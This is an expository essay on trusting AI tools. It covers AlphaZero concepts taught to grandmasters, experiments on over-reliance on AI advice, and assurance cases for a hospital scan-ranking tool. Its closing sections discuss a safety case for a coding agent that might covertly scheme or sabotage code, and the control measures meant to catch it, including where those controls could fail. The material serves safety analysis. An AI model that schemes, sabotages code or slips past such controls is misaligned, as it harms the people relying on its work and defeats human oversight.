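### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also learn concepts that a machine already uses. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the program's internal activity encoded many human chess concepts, although it had not been trained on any human games.

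Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity, v. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations. If z⁺ is the activity at some point along its preferred line of play and z⁻ the activity at the same point along a worse line, they looked for a direction with

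v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every point. Such a direction may represent something that AlphaZero is trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. With the inequality reversed, it may represent something that AlphaZero is trying to avoid.

Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove most of the concepts. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version on positions illustrating it, and trained it on some of these positions. They kept the concept only if the training helped the weaker version with others it had not seen, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter removed 27.1% of those left, because the patterns in human games could account for them just as well as the patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

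Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
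| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal prints the last result as 7 of 15, but its figure for the gain fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).)

The grandmasters' overall score rose from 25% to 46%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for changes measured in whole puzzles, as these are. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

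It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have realised that the puzzles rewarded strange moves and started to look for them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players this strong already look for such moves. They ruled out a similar explanation for the weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. A second group of strong players who studied random positions would have provided the same check for people.

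Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers struggled to put them into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. A player can learn to find such plans without being able to explain the idea they share, much as a radiologist may recognise a disease before she can describe its signs.

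Chess is an unusually safe subject for teaching people a model's concepts, because players can test a new idea in thousands of games. If a hospital taught its doctors the concepts inside a scan-reading tool, one of those concepts might be the mark left by the portable scanner. Learning it could make the doctors better at predicting the tool's ranking but worse at recognising collapsed lungs.

### When human concepts hold a model back

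AlphaZero's play supports the objection that human concepts limit performance. Chess players learn to value a queen at nine points and to avoid exchanging it for a knight and a bishop, which together are worth six. A program that had to judge every position by such rules might never have found AlphaZero's plan to give up the queen. A doctor's concepts may be incomplete in the same way, and a patient whose illness has a sign nobody has named would be better off with an unrestricted model.

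But some of the accuracy a model loses by having to use human concepts may not be worth keeping. On scans from their own sources, the COVID-19 models that relied on lettering would probably have beaten a model restricted to signs of disease in the lungs, but they lost much of their accuracy in Spain. Developers should therefore measure the accuracy lost to human concepts at hospitals that supplied no training data, where most local shortcuts stop working.

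If an unrestricted model still performs better there, doctors can study the patients it gets right and the concept model gets wrong. They may discover a missing concept, as with the fluid in the knee, and add it to the list. Grote and Buchholz describe a similar strategy for science, in which researchers use an opaque model to make a discovery, then work out which parts matter and build a simpler model. They say this is possible in principle, but that nobody has yet tried it on AlphaFold, the best-known program for predicting protein shapes.

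Until someone finds the missing concept, a hospital has to decide how many more missed scans it would accept in exchange for readable scores. Suppose the opaque scan-reading tool misses 5% of urgent scans and a concept bottleneck misses 7%. With 15 urgent scans a day, the bottleneck would miss about 110 more a year. Since the tool ranks each scan before a radiologist sees it, nobody could correct a wrong concept score in time to help the patient. The readable scores would help only afterwards, when someone investigates why a patient waited. A doctor grading a knee X-ray can correct the scores while looking at the image. If she notices when a score is wrong, the bottleneck might give better results there than the more accurate opaque model.

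## How people rely on AI: experiments and surveys

Even when a doctor can understand how a model works, she can correct it only if she notices that it is wrong. Good advice from an opaque model helps her patients only if she follows it. In experiments, researchers give people a task, show them an AI system's answer and record what they decide. In surveys, researchers ask members of the public how much they care about accuracy and explanation. The experiments and surveys give rather different impressions of how much explanations matter.

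### Two rates of reliance

Overreliance is accepting a system's wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting its correct advice. To measure both, researchers usually have people answer without help, then show them the advice and let them change their answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this two-step design.

Suppose a trainee judges whether each of 200 scans is urgent, with these results:

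| Trainee's first answer | AI's advice | Scans | Trainee right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Only the 60 cases where she and the AI disagreed show how she uses the advice. When she was wrong and the AI was right, she switched to the AI's answer in 30 of 40 cases, a rate of 0.75. When she was right and the AI was wrong, she kept her own answer in 8 of 20 cases, a rate of 0.40. Schemmer and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, proposed these two rates in 2023 and called them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

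Neither rate means much alone, since someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The trainee switched in 42 of the 60 disagreements, or 70%. Had she picked those 42 at random, she would have been right in about 34 of the 60: 28 where she switched to a correct answer and 6 where she kept one. She was right in 38, so she can tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

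An older measure, which ten of the 22 studies used, counts every final answer that agrees with wrong advice as overreliance. By that measure, she overrelied on the AI in 22 of the 30 cases where its advice was wrong. But in ten of those 22 cases she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice, so the AI didn't mislead her.

Her accuracy rose from 75% without the AI to 84% with it. The AI alone was right 85% of the time, so the hospital would have done slightly better using only the AI. If she had kept her own answer in 12 of the 20 cases instead of 8, the two together would have reached 86%, more than either achieved alone.

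The two-step design probably changes the behaviour it measures. Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which Buçinca and colleagues have studied as a remedy for overreliance. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few measures that helped. In ordinary use, people don't have to answer first. The scan-reading tool, for example, has already sorted the queue when the radiologist sits down, so rates from a two-step experiment may be better than those she would achieve at work.

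### Explanations and links from a language model

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw a response from an invented language model called Theta. They weren't told that Theta was right half the time. Each response came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants answered only once, after seeing Theta's response, so the researchers measured how often they agreed with it.

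| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so many participants presumably shared Theta's mistakes. Without knowing what each person would have answered before seeing Theta's answer, we can't tell how much of the 78.2% was overreliance in the stricter sense.

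Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, explanations raised agreement by 4.6 points without links, which taken by itself could be chance, and by 8.7 points with links. Links without explanations raised agreement when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong.

Explanations may still help people who use a more accurate system. At Theta's 50% accuracy, people with links alone gave the right answer 52.6% of the time, and those with both links and explanations did so 51.5% of the time. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been about 69% and 74%, while someone who accepted every answer would have scored 90%. Persuading people to follow a system helps more as the system becomes more accurate, but it also leads them to catch fewer of the remaining mistakes.

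Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. The links in the study were also real and mostly accurate, whereas commercial chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support the answer.

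Kim and colleagues found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People still agreed with the self-contradictory responses 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent wrong ones. Because the contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves.

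These explanations gave reasons why an answer was true, but were not presented as faithful accounts of how the model had reached it. Even so, nine of the 16 people in an earlier part of the study took ChatGPT's responses as at least a partial account of how it worked.

### Evidence on the same page

People may ignore links simply because following them is a nuisance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight claims each from fact-checking websites, with an AI system's verdict and its stated certainty. All participants could open the two documents that the system had used with one click on the same screen. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third got neither.

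Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants accepted the system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either rate. But explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking, since 83% of the group without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups.

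Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people judge the system well, whichever explanation they saw. That may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without it. Participants also chose between using the system's verdict and doing more research. Someone who always chose more research would never have over-relied on the system, even though a journalist who did that would never publish.

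Other experiments, on written explanations, have had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and hardly changed their accuracy. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked a much larger sample, 4,302 people without medical training, to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved performance. Perhaps it helped that people could compare the explanation with the report.

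### When checking is worth the effort

The results may conflict because checking an AI system's output takes effort, which people are more likely to make when they have a good reason. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this view, and Raees and Papangelis illustrate it with two tasks. People have good reason to check an AI system's draft of an email to their boss, because an unprofessional one could embarrass them, but little reason to check whether it has correctly labelled the mood of a tweet.

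On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when checking the system's answer takes much less effort than doing the task again. If a system advises a benefits officer to stop a woman's payments because she worked for three weeks in March, the officer can check her payslips in a minute. A coloured patch on a chest scan saves a radiologist much less work, since she still has to read the scan to know whether the patch shows a collapsed lung. She might reasonably skip the check if the tool is usually right and she has 299 other scans to read.

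The same reasoning suggests that people will rely on AI most uncritically where they are least able to judge it. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise rely more on advice as tasks get harder. Cognitive forcing works against this by requiring people to do some of the work themselves, which takes time the tool was supposed to save.

### What the experiments add up to

In the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

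People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The imaginary trainee, who improved with help but still did worse than the AI, is therefore fairly typical.

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made things worse than using the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks:

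| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they formed the hypothesis after seeing the results. If it's right, a doctor's final say is most likely to lower accuracy when a tool outperforms the hospital's staff, which is also when the hospital has most reason to buy it. Hospitals may still want doctors to have the final say for legal or ethical reasons.

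In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed an average gain (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps or hurts. The Swedish breast-screening trial is better evidence for dividing the work, because its software selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

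Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, came to a similar conclusion from 27 articles. In a comparison with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the AI's advice improved performance only slightly. The gain didn't depend significantly on whether the explanation scored the importance of each fact, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

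### Learning from the right answers

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues were unfair to people. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind it had any chance to learn. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never saw the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

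Seeing the right answers seems to matter most when participants are also shown explanations. With explanations but no right answers, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they did somewhat better (g = 0.3), although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. People who learn that an answer was wrong can start to recognize bad explanations. Without the right answers, they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

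The evidence for this is thin. The favourable figure comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and none of the papers compared the same task with and without feedback. Studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways, although the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for other study features one at a time. They say that only new experiments can establish causation.

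If they are right, the value of an explanation depends partly on how soon its user learns whether the system was correct. The radiologist eventually reads every scan, so she will discover which urgent ones the tool ranked low. But a benefits officer who stops a woman's payments on the system's advice may never learn that the woman was entitled to them, especially if the woman doesn't appeal.

### What people say they want

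People respond much more favourably to explanations in surveys. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was, in each of 20 uses, that someone could explain the AI's decision in non-technical terms, even if the AI performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided and AI that only recommended.

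People wanted explanations more when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. They also wanted explanations at every level of accuracy the researchers described, from 60% to 90%. So far, the results seem to support the view that reliability is not enough.

In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants had to choose between accuracy and explainability. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they preferred accuracy, slightly more so when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made people want explanations.

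The title's claim that the public puts accuracy first is a little strong. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so people must have disagreed a good deal. The slider also offered an unrealistic choice, since an AI that is never accurate is useless however well anyone can explain it. A hospital choosing between a tool that misses 5% of urgent scans and one that is easier to explain but misses 7% would learn little from the result. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

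The survey also did not distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. Someone who says that a parole board's AI should be explainable presumably wants the true reason for a decision, and might be much less keen on an explanation that only sounds right.

### Trust on a questionnaire

People trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable, but only slightly. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the correlation reflects what people said about a system more than what they did with it.

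Saying that one trusts a system does go with following it. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between participants' stated trust and how often they used the AI's verdict. People who trusted it less used the documents more. (The paper also gives negative correlations between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups, which is very hard to square with a positive one overall. One set of figures probably has the wrong sign.)

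*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, found that people who considered AI explainable also tended to report understanding it, and that those who reported understanding it tended to trust it more. These correlations don't show that the trust was justified, and the paper acknowledges that such a survey can't establish whether people relied on AI appropriately. Researchers would have to compare each person's trust with how well the system performed for that person, as the two-step experiments do.

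### What the laboratory and the survey leave out

The experiments use tasks with known answers, but their participants are often not the people who would use the AI in practice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Seven studies used a simulated AI system. A crowd worker loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer, while a radiologist who accepts one may have to explain a death. The radiologist therefore has more reason to check, and she knows more. But she also uses the tool for months, and may stop checking after it has been right a few hundred times. An experiment of 30 cases would miss both effects, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

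Studies of clinicians are closer to the hospital's situation. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Trust was not necessarily misplaced in the other 46, since many may not have measured it. In one of the 11, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. In three of the 11, researchers also saw signs of overreliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

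Surveys reach people whom the experiments leave out, including those who will never use an AI system but whose parole or medical treatment may depend on one. They can show what these people want, which a health service has reason to care about whether or not explanations improve its decisions. But respondents are imagining systems they have never used. They may say they want explanations but not read them when they are available, just as most of Kim's participants ignored the links.

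Neither the experiments nor the surveys tested the strongest philosophical argument for explanations, which is that they help people contest decisions. In the experiments, people made decisions with an AI system's help, and in the surveys they gave opinions about decisions in general. No participant had lost a benefit and had to argue for its return. An experiment could give people wrong decisions about themselves, show only some of them the reason, and compare how many in each group got the decision overturned. It could also include correct decisions, to check whether seeing the reason helped people overturn those too.

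## Assurance cases: joining the evidence into one argument

By now the head of radiology may have test results, a proof about a timer and a study of how her staff use the tool's ranking. Someone still has to combine this evidence into an argument for or against switching the tool on at the hospital. Engineers set out such an argument in an assurance case, which they call a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

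The argument is shaped like a tree. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, each claim rests on subclaims or directly on evidence, and every step needs a reason why the lower level is enough to establish the higher one.

### A case for the scan-reading tool

The hospital's top claim might cover version 3 of the tool, used for twelve months after installation to order the queue of adult chest scans from the hospital's fixed and portable scanners. It would state that the tool can put at least 90% of urgent scans in the first fifth of the queue while leaving no scan unread for more than two hours. Four subclaims support it.

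| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool puts at least 90% of this hospital's urgent scans in the first fifth of the queue | For 40 days the tool scored every scan without changing the queue, and it would have put 564 of 600 urgent scans (94%) in the first fifth |
| No scan waits more than two hours | A proof that the timer works, and records showing that radiologists can clear overdue scans in time |
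| Radiologists read low-ranked scans as carefully as before | In a rehearsal with old scans, they missed no more at the back of the queue than colleagues who read the same scans in order of arrival |
| The hospital will notice if the tool gets worse | A contract that forbids unannounced changes to the model, and a plan to count misplaced urgent scans every month |

The argument for the top step lists four ways the tool could harm a patient: it could rank her scan badly, leave a badly ranked scan unread for hours, make the radiologist careless about scans near the back of the queue, or change after the tests. If there is a fifth way, the case is incomplete even when all four subclaims are true. For instance, the software might crash and lose the queue, which the table doesn't cover.

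Doubts about subclaims also add up. If the head of radiology has a 5% doubt about each of four subclaims, her doubt about the whole case could be as high as 20%. Adding subclaims therefore doesn't necessarily make a case more convincing.

### Following one doubt to the end

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a radiologist notices that 480 of the 600 urgent scans came from the portable scanner, which leaves a mark in one corner of the image. The tool may be using that mark as a shortcut. The portable scanner takes 60 of the 300 scans each day, so a program that put every marked scan first would fill exactly the first fifth of the list and catch 80% of the urgent scans without examining the lungs.

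Nobody disputes that the tool caught 564 scans in those 40 days, but its performance may not carry over to the next twelve months, when the hospital might start using the portable scanner for everyone.

To find out, engineers black out that corner on all the saved scans and run the tool again. It now catches only 486 of the 600, or 81%. When they black out the opposite corner instead, it still catches 94%, so the loss comes from the missing mark, not the editing.

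The company retrains the model on images without that corner and calls it version 4. The hospital tests version 4 on the same saved scans, which the company has never had, and it catches 546 of the 600, or 91%. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 93%, so the evidence no longer supports a claim of at least 90%. The head of radiology lowers the claim to at least 88%. Her staff also have to repeat the rehearsal, because they did it with version 3.

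Version 4 may still detect portable scans by some other sign, such as the angle of the X-ray. She can't rule this out, so she adds the condition that the hospital keep using its two scanners as it does now, and she has the monthly count list each scanner separately. The final claim is more limited than the original, but the original depended partly on a mark in the corner of the image.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

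Bloomfield and Rushby call their version of the method Assurance 2.0. It requires engineers to state the theory behind each step, meaning the general reason why that kind of evidence supports that kind of claim. The step from 600 scans to a year's scans relies on sampling theory, which works only if the sample resembles the later scans. In an ordinary assurance case, an engineer might leave that condition unstated. Assurance 2.0 makes this condition a side-claim that needs its own support, and the portable scanner's mark is an objection to it.

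Engineers also have to say how much a piece of evidence favours the claim over its rivals. A score of 94% is likely if the tool reads lungs and fairly likely if it relies partly on the mark, so the score does little to show which is true. A tool that depended on the mark would be unlikely to score 91% with the mark blacked out, so that lower score is better evidence that the tool reads lungs.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers then examine the whole argument. They check whether the top claim would follow if everything below it were true. They search for defeaters and check whether the argument still holds despite them. Finally, they judge how much doubt remains and whether that doubt is acceptable for the decision being made.

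The standard is that a case should be indefeasible, meaning that no known doubt overturns it. This is stricter than asking whether the evidence favours the claim on balance, because one unanswered doubt can overturn an otherwise well-supported case. But which doubts are known depends on who has looked for them. At a hospital where nobody had thought about the scanners, the first version of the case would have seemed to meet the standard, and readers could not have told from the document that a doubt was missing.

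### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the fire hazard that probably killed them. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The safety case was meant to test that assumption, but they treated it as paperwork to confirm it.

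Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that the method itself encourages this mistake. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence as support, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could become dangerous. Searching for defeaters does much the same, but the people searching are often those who wrote the argument and want to finish it.

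It is hard to tell whether assurance cases make systems safer. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources for NASA in 2017 and interviewed about a dozen practitioners. They found claims of many benefits, supported mostly by professional experience. The effect is also hard to measure from accident rates. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so nobody could be sure how much of any later improvement was due to the safety cases.

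A smaller question, whether the assurance case format helps reviewers notice faults, would be easier to test. Researchers could plant faults in a set of evidence, give it to some reviewers as an assurance case and to others as an ordinary report, and count the faults each group found.

### The case that nobody understands

The paperwork problem may get worse now that language models can write assurance cases. A hospital could request a 200-page case and receive it the same afternoon, with every claim neatly supported and every term used consistently. The head of radiology might sign it without being able to say what its argument depends on.

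In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) proposes that organisations assess whether the people making a decision understand the system and the case for it. He takes this to be the original purpose of safety cases. Guidance for British nuclear sites, for example, treats a safety case as a way for those responsible to show that they understand the risks. Writing a good case by hand used to be reasonable evidence that its authors understood it, but generating one is not.

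People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Bloomfield cites research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they know how something works until asked to explain it step by step. A well-written case may strengthen this illusion, because readers follow each sentence and mistake that for understanding the whole.

Bloomfield is open to automation, and worked on a research project, funded by the American military, that built software to assemble assurance cases from stored theories and evidence. He hopes that reviewers could then check a few reusable theories instead of every line. But he also lists defeaters for this hope. A theory may be as hard to check as the case it replaces, reviewers may argue less when they receive a finished document, and a generated case may be perfectly coherent but have little to do with how the system operates. He wants to judge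 such tools by whether they improve people's understanding as well as how much time they save.

### Understanding and being true enough

Bloomfield uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition of understanding. By this definition, a person understands a topic when they can use what they have learned to reason, explain and act. Their beliefs about it must support one another and have some basis in fact, and the person must be willing to revise those beliefs when new evidence conflicts. Collecting more facts does not necessarily bring someone closer to understanding.

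Elgin also argues that an account can provide understanding without being entirely true. Maps of underground railways, for example, show the wrong distances, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way. She calls such a useful inaccuracy a felicitous falsehood and says that it can be "true enough" for a purpose. The hospital's case contains one because it counts all urgent scans equally, although a collapsed lung is usually more dangerous than a mild pneumonia. That is true enough for judging whether the tool separates urgent scans from the rest, but not for choosing between two urgent patients.

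An ordinary assumption is different because its author does not know whether it is true. The hospital assumes that next year's patients will resemble this year's, and it would be glad to learn that they will. The distances on the railway map are already known to be wrong, and correcting them would not improve the map.

A set of beliefs can fit together and still be wrong, as many conspiracy theories do, so Elgin wants evidence to connect an account to the world. Evidence does this by being a sample of the thing in question. A scrap of cloth, for example, shows the colour and texture of the whole roll, but not how a suit would fit. Similarly, 600 urgent scans taken in summer show how the tool performs in summer, but may be a poor sample of how it performs in a winter with a flu epidemic.

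Bloomfield adds a warning from the philosopher Hannah Arendt that people first try to fit unprecedented events into categories they already have. He thinks some disasters happen because nobody had a category for the danger. Reviewers should therefore be suspicious of an assurance case that accommodates every awkward fact without changing.

### Two documents about understanding

Bloomfield proposes adding two documents to an assurance case. One is the Understanding Basis, an argument that the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. Its writers list the simplifications in the case and defend each as true enough, show what connects the argument to the real world, and compare the case with what people outside the project know. At the hospital, they would have to defend counting urgent scans the same as other scans, and explain why the case depends so heavily on 40 days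 of scans.

The Personal Understanding Statement is a small assurance case that the decision-maker makes about herself. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the top claim is that her understanding is sufficient for this decision. She has to show that she understands the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why she is making this decision rather than another. A head of radiology might know everything about the tool and still fail on the last point if hiring another radiologist would have helped more patients.

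For each of these, the method asks whether she can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for a decision about an AI coding agent, a language model that writes software. Some of them are:

| Ability | Test | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Explain the system to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions | The colleague can correctly restate the dangers and the safeguards |
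| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how the agent's code could come to harm someone | The routes match those in the case, and any extra ones stand up to questioning |
| Predict | Say which claims would weaken after each of six changes that an expert has kept secret, such as halving the time available for human oversight | At least five answers are right or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis | The person finds and explains all of them |
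| Revise | Suppose the measured success of the code checks proves unreliable, and say how to repair the case | The repair follows the rules of Assurance 2.0 |

The prediction test seems especially hard to pass by reading fluently without understanding. An expert could tell the head of radiology that the portable scanner will be used for all patients from Monday, and ask how this affects the assurance case. If she understands the case, she will answer that the 88% figure no longer has any support, but that the two-hour limit still holds provided the radiologists can keep up. Someone who had only read the summary might say that the tool had passed its tests.

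She doesn't have to understand everything herself. She may rely on an engineer's understanding of the timer if she knows the timer's role in the case and can give good reasons for trusting the engineer. She also lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. She may never learn how the model's layers work, but that may not matter if its results are well tested. If she doesn't understand why the corner of the image mattered, she has to learn, find someone she can justifiably rely on, or postpone the decision.

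She should also record any unease, even if she cannot yet explain it. Barrett and colleagues treat unease as a reason to search for something the case has left out or played down. They use the term "pathological coherence" for an argument that is coherent only because its authors have suppressed doubts, ignored dissenting experts or drawn the system's boundary to exclude the problem.

### A trial of the method

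Barrett and colleagues tried the method over 12 weeks with a team of four. In their main scenario, an imaginary company has robots that work beside people. It must decide whether to let a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 write the robots' software, even though the agent might make mistakes or secretly sabotage the code.

The team began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind had argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). This case was of little use to the imaginary company. It concerned use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than a billion dollars, but the company wanted to avoid any death or any loss above 10 million dollars. The case also had unanswered defeaters.

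One of these shows how a defeater can change a design. DeepMind's argument treated oversight designed for people as if it would work equally well on an AI, but an AI can write far more code than a person and may act faster than a reviewer can respond. The team withdrew the assumption and put five controls in its place:

- Software blocks any code that does not correspond to an approved request.
- Several different automated tools check the code in an environment that the agent cannot alter.
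- Another program looks for harm spread across several changes, each of which seems innocent alone.
- Two people review safety-relevant changes without first seeing the agent's explanation.
- If the company detects sabotage, it suspends the agent and withdraws its code.

These controls also have defeaters. For example, the automated tools may all miss the same faults, in which case several tools are no better than one. There is no evidence yet that the controls work, because the company is imaginary. The team therefore also changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence.

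The numbers in the case are also unfinished. Its top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The team allocated half of this risk to human malice and split the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. An agent could scheme through the robots' code or by attacking the company's own systems, but the team's draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to the robots' code and leaves nothing for the attacks. The team also notes that nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. Testing alone could hardly support it, because the 3/n rule would require 30,000 three-month periods without harm.

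Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method is "generative" because trying to justify their understanding led them to improve the system and the decision. That is encouraging, but the trial cannot show that the new method caused the improvements, since reviewers had already found serious problems in DeepMind's case and no other team worked on the same decision with an ordinary safety case. Bloomfield, who devised the method, is also one of the trial's authors.

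The best evidence for the additions comes from comparing the draft with British guidance on employees who betray their employers. The team realised that it had paid little attention to the agent influencing staff or helping an outside attacker, or to the theft of commercial secrets. The search for felicitous falsehoods was also useful, although none of the four candidates was true enough. Three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

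The trial provides the least evidence about the Personal Understanding Statement, because nobody took the tests. Barrett and colleagues say they devised tests for all five abilities on each of the four things a decision-maker must understand, but the entry for revising the safety argument reads "Test not yet developed". In some of the other tests, the decision-maker would mark her own answers, which is a poor safeguard against an illusion of understanding.

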